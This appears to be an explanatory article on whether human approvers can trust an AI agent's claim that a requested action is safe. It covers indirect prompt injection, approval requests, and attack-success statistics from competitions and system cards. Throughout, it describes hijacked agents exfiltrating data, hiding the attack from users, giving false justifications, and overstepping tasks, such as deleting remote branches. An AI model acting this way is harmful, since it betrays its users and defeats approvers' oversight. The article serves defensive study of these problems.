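# Whether a human approver can trust an AI agent's assurance that its action is safe

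## AI agents, approval requests and planted instructions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent can act on its own mistake by sending an email, deleting a folder or completing a purchase, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore make their agents stop before certain actions and send an approval request, which asks a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the action.

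An approver who does not understand an action can ask the agent whether it is safe. But the agent may have recently read text that a stranger wrote to change what it does. If that text changed the action, it may also have changed the agent's assurance that the action is safe. How serious this problem is depends on how agents run.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request and standing instructions into a single text, the prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces further tokens. These form either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is the exact instruction to a tool, with its arguments, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software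 runs the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check supplier invoices against the company's records. The assistant might make one tool call to search the mailbox, another to open an email, and another to open a spreadsheet of payments. Each result is added to the end of the prompt. By the time the model compares any figures, the prompt contains one line written by the user and several pages written by other people.

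Earlier material mostly stays in an agent's prompt. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a condensed version. The software adds the user's later messages to the end of the same history. So when a user asks the agent about an action it has proposed, the model bases its reply on everything before the question, including any emails from other people.

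The pieces of the prompt do carry labels for their roles, which Bolin lists in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. These labels indicate how much weight the model should give each piece, but they are only more input, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. With a database, a programmer can send instructions and data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data and train models to prioritize instructions, but David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. *Indirect Prompt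 Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes much the same problem in agents that browse the web, where instructions and third-party data share one natural-language context with no reliable boundary between them.

OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, according to its *Understanding prompt injections*. This training makes a model less likely to obey untrusted instructions, but the approver still has no guarantee that the model ignored them in any particular run.

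### Approval requests

Products differ in what triggers an approval request. For Operator, an early browsing agent, OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* gives the example of buying the wrong pair of shoes, which would be a nuisance. The resulting policy called for safeguards, including explicit confirmation, on actions such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events.

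Coding agents tend to use a boundary instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. By default, on a user's own machine, the sandbox lets Codex write only inside the current project folder and blocks network access. Under the usual settings, Codex asks before it edits a file outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. It can also ask before calls to connected apps that declare side effects, and it always asks when an app declares a call destructive, a safeguard that depends on the declaration being accurate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it modifies files or runs commands, except for a fixed set of read-only commands.

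Agents that run in the background need such rules even more, because nobody is watching. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, keep working across a user's connected apps after the user has left. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they ask for approval before sensitive actions. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users can define what a dot may do on its own.

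The approver usually has more than two possible answers. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a typical request to run a command includes a short description, the command itself and the question of whether to proceed. The approver can say yes, say yes and stop further requests for commands of the same pattern, or say no. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that lasts into future sessions on the same project, so one hurried answer can cover many later actions. Some requests also offer a switch to a mode in which a reviewer, a separate AI model that judges a proposed action before it runs, makes most of the decisions.

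Most requests also let the approver attach a comment. If the approver picks yes, Claude Code runs the action before passing the comment to the agent, so the agent can't answer a question in the comment until after the action has run. To get an answer beforehand, the approver has to refuse, either with the question attached or with a bare no, which stops the turn.

The program around the model enforces these permission rules, so text in a prompt can change what the agent tries to do but not what the program allows. An approval request is worth having when someone may have manipulated the agent, mainly because the manipulated agent still has to stop and wait. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a security expectation that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen silently. In ChatGPT, when the software detects that the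 agent is about to pass something it learned in the conversation to a third party, the software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. If it asks, the protection depends on what the user decides and on what basis.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term used since 2022, means instructions planted in content an agent reads, which the agent follows as if they came from its user. The content might be a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written. A hijacked agent is one that is currently following planted instructions against its user's wishes.

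Security researchers also use "prompt injection" for a simpler case, direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types the malicious instruction into the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in indirect prompt injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker writes to the source and does not interact with the agent directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 against a range of applications that used language models. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV, which a recruiter's AI system treats as an instruction about how to handle the application. Only the indirect kind raises a problem for an honest approver, so "prompt injection" without a qualifier means the indirect kind from here on.

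An instruction in untrusted content is not necessarily an attack. An invoice from an outside supplier, for example, gives a sum, a due date and an account to pay, and an agent that prepares the payment may be doing exactly what its user wants. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore counts an instruction as an injection only if it comes from a source with no authority over the task and the resulting action fails to serve the objective the user authorized. A filter that looks only at the content cannot check whether the action serves that objective. Someone or something has to compare the action with the task, and in products with approval requests, this is often the approver.

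Planted text has also become harder to recognize. OpenAI says early attempts could be as crude as editing a Wikipedia article to address visiting AI agents. The most effective attacks it now sees look more like social engineering, which gives people a believable reason to do the wrong thing. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But planted text in this newer style gives the agent a reason as well as an instruction, and a busy person might accept that reason too.

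### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this sort of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write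 in that directory and let it overwrite the billing file.

Hardy blames the problem on the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to keep them apart or indicate which one it was using. He does not blame the code that produced the output, which was correct when its programmers wrote it. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

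An agent is in a similar position, because it can often reach files, stored passwords and internal services that an outsider cannot. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who steers an agent through planted text to the customer in a confused deputy case. The parallel is not exact, because Tymshare's customer was the compiler's own user, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party. David C sees a deeper difference in that engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because mixing instructions and data is part of how it works. On this view, designers can make the attack less likely and less damaging but cannot rule it out.

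Nobody at Tymshare could have asked the compiler whether it was safe to write to that file, but an agent will answer such a question, and this further difference is the one that matters to an approver.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Prompt injection is only one of the ways an agent comes to propose something harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four:

1. Overeager behavior. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
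2. Honest mistakes. The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will reach. It might take a shared resource for one that exists only for testing.
3. Prompt injection. Planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, and the cases it has adapted from the log are mundane. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the job in the queue with the closest name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

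How much an approver should believe an agent depends on the cause of the unsafe action, even though, as Anthropic points out, the right defense against all four causes is to block the action. An overeager or mistaken agent may sincerely call an action safe, but the error in its judgment then carries over into its answer. If an agent has been hijacked, an outsider may have influenced the answer. A misaligned model's answer would also be unreliable, but Anthropic wrote, around the time of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, that it did not see this cause in practice. The first three causes matter most for the everyday approval of an agent's actions.

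### The invoice request

In the supplier invoice example, the agent has searched the user's mailbox and opened a dozen emails, most of them ordinary bills. One contains planted text. The software adds that email to the prompt with the others, and the agent reads it the same way.

The agent's next tool call would email a spreadsheet of customers to an address outside the company. Sending email requires confirmation, so the software holds the call and shows the user an approval request. The user does not recognize the address, though it could plausibly belong to the supplier or a firm the supplier uses. The user refuses for now and asks, "Is this safe?" The agent replies that the address is the supplier's verification service.

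Both conditions for an injection hold here. Whoever wrote the planted text had no authority over the task, and matching invoices to payments does not require sending a customer list outside the company. The agent is the deputy in Hardy's sense because it could open the spreadsheet when the outsider could not.

The user does not know that the email contains planted text, and could explain the request in several ways. The supplier may really run a verification service that the user's company has agreed to use. The agent may have decided on its own that an outside check would be helpful, or it may have attached the wrong spreadsheet. Or someone may have hijacked it. The agent could give the same one-sentence answer in any of these cases, and apart from that answer the user has only the request itself and whatever they remember about the supplier.

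## Why the agent's answer may be worth little as evidence

The agent told the user that the unfamiliar address belonged to the supplier's verification service. How much this should reassure the user depends on how likely the agent would have been to give the same reply if the action were harmful.

### What counts as an assurance

An assurance is the agent's statement that a tool call it requests, with its exact arguments, is safe. A call is safe if it serves what the user authorized and does no damage the user would have refused to accept. An agent that correctly judges matching invoices to be harmless can still be wrong that emailing a particular spreadsheet to a particular address is safe.

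People easily confuse an assurance with a description of the action or a reason for it. In the invoice case, the agent would be describing the action if it said that the tool call emails a customer spreadsheet to a certain address, and giving a reason if it explained how that helps with the invoices. Both can be accurate even if the action is harmful. In an independent check, the user gets information about the action without going through the agent, for example by phoning the supplier on the number in an old contract.

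The user asked whether the action was safe and will probably hear the agent's reply as a yes, so the reply works as an assurance even though it never used the word "safe". It is more useful than a bare yes because it makes a claim that the user can check with the supplier. If the supplier confirms the claim, the user should be persuaded by the supplier's word, because the agent's reply only showed the user what to ask.

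Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, design a permission system around this distinction. The agent must attach a structured explanation to each tool call, and the system treats the explanation as unproven claims. A server compares some of these claims, such as the operation, the destination and the number of records, with facts it holds independently of the agent. The explanation can include a free-text summary, but the summary grants no authority, however sensible it sounds.

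### The argument

The case against relying on an assurance has five steps:

1. The agent has read untrusted content.
2. That content may have hijacked it.
3. Whatever steers the agent's actions can also steer its answers.
4. A hijacked agent may therefore say "safe" whether or not the action is safe.
5. So the answer cannot separate the cases the approver worries about from the rest.

The argument is based on the idea that an answer is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody learns the temperature from it. Some steps in the argument are less secure than others, though, and several are only claims that something may happen.

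### Whether the agent has read anything untrusted

Sometimes no outsider has had a chance to manipulate the agent. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to rename a variable in a project that nobody else has worked on, and the agent opens nothing else. The approver then has no reason to discount the agent's answer for manipulation, but the answer is still only as reliable as the agent's own judgment, which is sometimes wrong.

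Sessions in which the agent has read nothing written by strangers are rarer than they look. Most software projects contain documentation written by strangers, and *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed some unsafe instructions planted in a project's documentation files. In long sessions, Codex replaces the history with a summary when it grows too long, so a line from an email could remain in the summary after the email itself is gone.

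An approver who wants to know what the agent has read should look at the record of its tool calls, which the software around the model can keep. Asking the agent whether it has seen anything suspicious only produces another assurance. Zhu and Wang's server likewise keeps its own record of untrusted sources, and it denies a call if the agent's explanation leaves one out.

An agent may also read planted text without obeying it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), two undefended agents could see planted content, but it achieved its purpose in only about a tenth of the runs examined. The argument still holds because it requires only that hijacking be possible, but the weight an approver gives it should depend on how likely hijacking is.

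### How an injection can reach the answer

A planted email that changes an agent's actions may also change its answers, partly because the model that issued the tool call also answers the user's question, usually with the email still in its prompt. Experiments also support this inference, within limits. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, planted text affected what an agent proposed, the reasons it gave and what it said later in the conversation. In one part of the study, GPT-5 acted as both the agent and a simulated user in 25 tasks. When the user resisted a suggestion, 31.3% of the agent's immediate replies still supported the planted goal, compared with 20.8% without the attack.

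*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state followed cues in the context, such as the wording of a tool's description, and did not reflect how the models were functioning. An explicit instruction to ignore the wording did not easily remove the effect.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports a more extreme result. Ou asked six fairly small open-weight models for a haiku on one topic and altered their internal activations so that they behaved as if the request had named another. When Ou then made them quote the request, they gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou could score the poems from four of the models, and 99% of those poems were also on the wrong topic. An attacker who can only send an email cannot alter a model's activations, so the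 result doesn't show how often prompt injections succeed. But it shows that a model can misreport its task as well as carry out the wrong one, even though the true request is still in its prompt.

### Sincere errors

A hijacked agent can give a false assurance without lying. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a detector that reads an agent's internal activations and flags actions the agent itself regards as unauthorized, then tested it on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. At a setting that raised false alarms on 10% of ordinary actions, the detector flagged only 7% of injected actions by the model gpt-oss and 9% of those by Gemma-4. It may have missed the rest because the agents, judging by their written reasoning, mistook the planted text for the user's own instruction. Gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of its injected tool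 calls.

An agent in that state would be making an honest mistake if it called the action safe. An approver looking for evasiveness would find none, because the agent would not be hiding anything. Fayyazi and colleagues could detect many of the injected actions after they recalibrated the detector on examples of injection, so hijacking leaves a trace inside the model, but the approver sees only the agent's reply.

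Some planted text misstates facts instead of giving orders. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the two agents were least likely to point out manipulation when the content misrepresented the state of things or what the agent was observing, and most likely when it targeted their objective. An agent that has accepted a false claim about the supplier will repeat it to the approver as true, with no intent to deceive.

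Hijacked agents can also conceal what they are doing from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition that scored attacks partly on whether the agent concealed them.

### Injections that say nothing about later questions

An attacker who wants a file has to get the agent to send it, but may not have planned for the user to ask whether sending it is safe. If the planted text only redirects the agent's action, the agent might answer that the instruction to send the file came from one of the emails, which would expose the attack.

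This is a good objection, and the results of *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* support it as well as the argument. Even under attack, more than two-thirds of the replies to a resisting user did not serve the planted goal, so a hijacked agent won't necessarily defend its action to the end.

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) assumes an adversary who controls everything the agent produces, including its reasoning and summaries. Weng argues that an approver who trusts the agent's narration then has no reliable signal. Most attacks will fall short of this worst case, but it is still a sensible assumption when a mistake would do serious harm, because attackers who learn that approvers ask questions have a reason to prepare for them. The approver can't tell from a reassuring reply whether an attacker prepared it.

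The fifth step is therefore too strong. A hijacked agent's answer may help the approver tell harmful actions from safe ones, but the approver doesn't know how much it helps, and the attacker has some influence over that.

### Whether a direct question prompts the agent to reconsider

An agent that is busy with a task may overlook something it would recognize if asked. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, gave agents fabricated information meant to influence how they ranked products, jobs and rental listings. When asked directly whether the material was real, most models identified it as fake almost perfectly, but the models almost never pointed out the manipulation while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at most 10% of the runs in which the material arrived through a search tool, and in one example it called the material fabricated and promoted the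 item anyway.

So a question can draw out knowledge that the agent didn't use when it acted. But the researchers knew which claim was false and asked about it. An approver who asks "Is this safe?" doesn't know where the problem is, or whether there is one. Davidson and colleagues also found that models were much worse at telling invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. They scored between 0.56 and 0.71 on that test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invoice agent would have similar trouble with a verification service that the supplier really had launched last month.

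Other results are less encouraging. Ou added warnings to the prompt, including one that named the true topic, but under 5% of the resulting poems were on that topic alone. Models sometimes noticed the contradiction and attributed it to a mistake by the user. Fayyazi and colleagues studied agents that had exceeded their authority without any injection. Reminding the agents to check the final report against their actions increased the number of false reports. A stricter request for evidence behind every claim reduced false reports from 80% to 31% in one model but raised them from 16% to 42% in another.

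A pointed question seems worth asking if it costs little, but these experiments give no reason to expect that it will undo a hijacking.

### What an honest agent knows

The agent has opened a dozen emails that the user may never have read. If nobody has manipulated it, asking it may be the quickest way to learn that the supplier announced a verification service in June. A user who ignores everything the agent says loses that information.

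However, only the user knows some of the relevant context. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some decisions depend on preferences, boundaries and a tolerance for risk that the user never put into the prompt. A more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. In the invoice case, the user may know that the company never shares customer lists with suppliers. If so, no fact about the address would make the action acceptable.

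An agent's answer is most useful when it points to something outside the agent that the user can check. If the agent says only "Yes, it's safe," the user has to rely entirely on its judgment, but if it says "The supplier's email of June 3 announces the service," the user can open the email and contact the sender.

### Thompson's compiler

The problem of using a suspect component to check itself long predates language models. Thompson (1984) explained it with a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The C compiler is written in C, so an existing copy has to translate the next one's source code. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a back door whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this alteration, so he made a second one, which recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both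 alterations into the new copy. He could then delete both from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them.

A programmer who checks a suspect compiler by reading its source and rebuilding it has to use that same compiler for the rebuild. An approver who asks an agent to vouch for its own action is in much the same position. For a related reason, Wang and colleagues call safety rules written in plain language "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". The agent itself has to interpret and obey those rules, and a hijacking could also affect how it interprets them.

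The two cases differ in several ways, mostly to the approver's advantage. Thompson's compiler was permanently compromised and acted the same way every time, whereas a hijacked agent is usually an ordinary model with a bad prompt, and starting a new session without the planted email ends the hijacking. Thompson's alteration also left no trace in the source code, but planted text was once readable in a mailbox or on a web page, and somebody may be able to find it there. Thompson designed his compiler to hide the alteration, a precaution that many injections lack.

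Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting any statement about it. That doesn't help against prompt injection, because a user can have good reason to trust the company that built the agent and still receive an answer shaped by instructions in a stranger's email.

A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a later countermeasure from David A. Wheeler's PhD dissertation. Wheeler's method uses a second compiler with a separate origin to rebuild the suspect compiler from source, then compares the results, so the check doesn't rely on trusting the suspect compiler.

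### What the answer does to the risk

An approver can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the agent's answer should change their estimate of the risk. They multiply the odds that the action is safe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer if the action is safe divided by its probability if the action is harmful. If the agent is equally likely to give the answer in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay the same.

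In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 of 10,000 approval requests (2%) are harmful. The agent answers "safe" for 95% of the 9,800 safe requests, or 9,310, and raises a concern about the other 490. How much its "safe" is worth as evidence then depends on how it answers for the 200 harmful requests.

Suppose first that all 200 harmful actions come from hijacked agents, which say "safe" 98% of the time. The approver then hears "safe" 9,506 times, and 196 of those actions, or about 2.1%, are harmful. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.98, or 0.97, so the approver has learned almost nothing.

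If all 200 harmful actions come from honest mistakes instead, and the agent calls 30% of them safe, only 60 receive that answer. The risk after a "safe" answer falls to about 0.6%. The ratio is now about 3.2, so asking the agent is useful.

With half of each, 98 hijackings and 30 mistakes receive an all-clear, and the risk falls only to about 1.4%. The risk of an honest mistake drops from 1% to about 0.3%, but the risk of a hijacking stays at about 1%. The all-clear therefore doesn't help an approver who worries mainly about hijacking.

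Asking the agent again adds little evidence. Even if it made an independent judgment each time, two "safe" answers in a row would lower the risk only from 1.4% to about 1.2%. In practice, the second answer comes from the same prompt as the first and is likely to repeat its errors.

### Warnings and all-clears

A warning has a much larger effect than an answer of "safe". In the mixed case, the agent warns about 72 of the 200 harmful requests and 490 of the safe ones. About 12.8% of the requests it warns about are harmful, over six times the original 2%. An answer of "safe" reduces the odds of harm by a factor of about 1.5, while a warning increases them by a factor of about 7.

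This depends partly on the chosen rates, under which the agent seldom warns about safe actions. If it raised concerns about 20% of them instead of 5%, a warning would raise the estimated risk only to about 3.5%. But whatever the exact figures, a warning is more likely than an all-clear to reflect the agent's own judgment, because an attacker who wants an action approved has an incentive to produce an all-clear and none to produce a warning.

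Zhu and Wang build this asymmetry into their permission system. The system sends an action for review if the agent declares high uncertainty, but gives no weight to a declaration of low uncertainty. The agent's risk rating can never lower the server's.

Warnings can mislead too. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that fabricated warnings led agents to withhold legitimate actions, so an attacker could use false alarms to obstruct work. A warning is a good reason to pause and check, but it doesn't prove that the action is harmful.

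*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in safety testing. In one example, a tester wants to know whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. A clean record over 520 trials favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.3, while a single harmful output in those trials favors the higher rate by about 1.5. The gap grows for rarer failures, because the tester would then expect a clean record at either rate.

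Silence is even weaker evidence than an explicit "safe". If an attacker fully controls what the agent says, the agent will request approval without comment whether the action is harmless or disastrous, so the lack of a warning is no evidence that the action is safe. Agents that resist an injection are often silent too. In *Where You Inject Matters*, GPT-4o ignored the planted instruction in 81.3% of the failed attacks where it had retrieved the text, and openly refused in 0.7%. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly identified manipulation in 43.4% of the runs in which it resisted, and GLM-5 did so in 18.0%. When a user sees no warning, the agent may have met no attack, quietly ignored one, or be carrying one out.

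Investigators of a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute used a rule that also fits an approver's situation. They instructed an AI model weighing the evidence to set aside the agent's own claims and look at the results of the agent's tool calls. The model was to count something's absence as evidence only if one explanation clearly predicted that it would be present. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) includes these instructions.

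### The share of hijackings and the cost of harm

The value of the agent's answer as evidence depends heavily on what share of harmful requests come from hijackings, which the approver rarely knows. The table varies that share and keeps the other invented numbers fixed.

| Share of harmful requests that are hijackings | Risk after "safe" | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
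| 25% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 12.8% |
| 75% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

In the last row, a warning surprisingly lowers the risk below 2%. If hijacking is the only danger and hijacked agents almost never warn, the agents that warn are mostly ones that nobody has hijacked. No approver could safely rely on this result, because they would have to be certain that the agent makes no honest mistakes. The row still shows that a warning's value comes from cases in which the agent is using its own judgment.

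The share of the risk that comes from hijacking also varies between requests. A request to edit a file in a private project belongs near the top of the table. The invoice request belongs near the bottom, because the agent has just read a dozen emails from outsiders and now wants to send customer data to a stranger. Its starting risk is presumably also well above 2%. If that risk is 20% and hijackings account for nine-tenths of it, an answer of "safe" lowers it to about 19%.

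Approving makes sense when the risk multiplied by the cost of harm is smaller than the chance that the action is safe multiplied by the cost of refusing a safe action. If refusing a safe email costs $20 in delay and the risk is 2%, the approver should approve if the possible harm is below about $980. In the mixed case, an all-clear from the agent raises that limit to about $1,450, and a warning lowers it to about $136.

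The agent's assurance therefore changes the right decision only when the possible harm is between $980 and $1,450. If the harm is smaller, the user could have approved without asking, and if it is larger, the user should refuse even when the agent says the action is safe. If honest mistakes were the only danger, the upper limit would be about $3,100. A leaked customer list could easily cost more than that, so in the invoice case the user shouldn't approve on the agent's word alone, even under the most favorable of these assumptions.

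## How often agents are hijacked and whether they hide it

The calculations above used invented figures for how many harmful requests come from hijacked agents and how often those agents call their actions safe. Researchers have repeatedly measured how often attacks succeed, but they have mostly relied on agents' end-of-task reports as an indirect measure of what hijacked agents tell their users.

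### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack agents without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them, or about 3%. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of what it read, such as an email or a file. The harmful action always resembled the task. For instance, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

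Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability only weakly predicted a model's resistance, and model family and training seemed to matter more. All 13 models are now out of date, but the competition is still useful because of how the organizers defined success.

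Two judges scored 32 of the 41 scenarios. The tool judge was a program that compared the agent's tool calls and their arguments with the harmful call the attacker wanted. The response judge was an AI model that scored the agent's final visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. One criterion always required the reply to conceal the planted instruction and the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user about what the agent had done. Of the other nine scenarios, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the response judge.

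The headline rates therefore measure hijacking and concealment together. If an agent took the harmful action but told the user, the attack usually counted as a failure. So attackers may have hijacked Opus 4.5 in more than 0.5% of attempts, and the figure doesn't show what share of the hijackings stayed hidden.

### How often the final report hid the attack

The paper also gives results for each judge, which allow a rough estimate of how many runs with the harmful action also satisfied the response judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those runs seem to have satisfied the response judge too, since 53% of 16% is roughly its overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, that share was about 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its overall rate.

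Opus 4.5 did not necessarily confess in the other three-quarters of those runs. Under the organizers' sample criteria, a reply could fail because it sounded hesitant, or because it described the action neutrally in a scenario that called for a false justification. A user might notice nothing wrong in such a reply.

The 53% and 24% may also be too high. Attackers saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. They had little reason to submit an attempt in which the agent revealed the attack. They were also competing on concealment, and an attacker who cared only about the action might put less effort into hiding it.

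Under the sample criteria for concealment, an attack failed if the agent asked for confirmation before acting, so the competition didn't examine what happens after an approval request. A product with such requests makes the agent pause even if it would have gone straight ahead, and the user can then question the agent. The competition's users read only a final report, after the harm was done.

Its attackers also knew more than most real ones would. They could see the conversation so far, they knew the exact tool call they needed to produce, and they could keep trying. The organizers asked companies to switch off additional filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound on what attackers can achieve in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in everyday use. That bound doesn't cover attacks that develop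 over a longer conversation, which is where an approver would ask the agent whether its action is safe.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested newer models in Claude Code and Codex. It used 72 injection scenarios and ran each of them 10 times against each model. An attack succeeded if the agent's action would have done the user irreversible harm outside the test, for example through financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results:

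| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with a reviewer | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No reviewer | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review, with a reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access, no reviewer | 19.03% |

The rates without a reviewer matter more for judging an agent's assurances, because they show how often the agent itself tries to do what the attacker wants. If the 0.09% rate covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which is too few to show how much protection the reviewer added for Claude. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer reduced successes from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42.

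Anthropic commissioned the test, but Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from it. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the test. They were therefore new to every model tested, but Anthropic has had more opportunity than OpenAI to learn from Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Attacks developed against the newer Claude models might also have worked better on them. Trajectory Labs connected the agents to the browser with its own software, so the test left out any safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

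Zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a true rate above zero. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true rate of 0.4% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no successes. But 10 runs of the same attack are likely to have similar outcomes. If all 10 always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent attempts, and a model with a true rate of 4% would have about the same chance of showing no successes.

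### Results for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains more detailed results. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 (reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and the models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Their hijacking rates could be higher or lower, because a more capable model isn't always more resistant. In Anthropic's coding and browser tests without extra safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Fable 5.1, which was then Anthropic's most capable model.

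One test used 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Against Opus 5, they succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 15. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts. For most of those companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

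These rates depend on which attacks are in the collection. When Opus 5 was new, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. Gray Swan has since added 670 attacks, and other test conditions have changed, so the increase to 4.8% doesn't mean Opus 5 became weaker.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attacks built for particular scenarios. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios themselves and gave it 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks first developed against Opus 4.7, with 10 attempts at each scenario. Some tests added probes, software that checks tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

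| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, with or without probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
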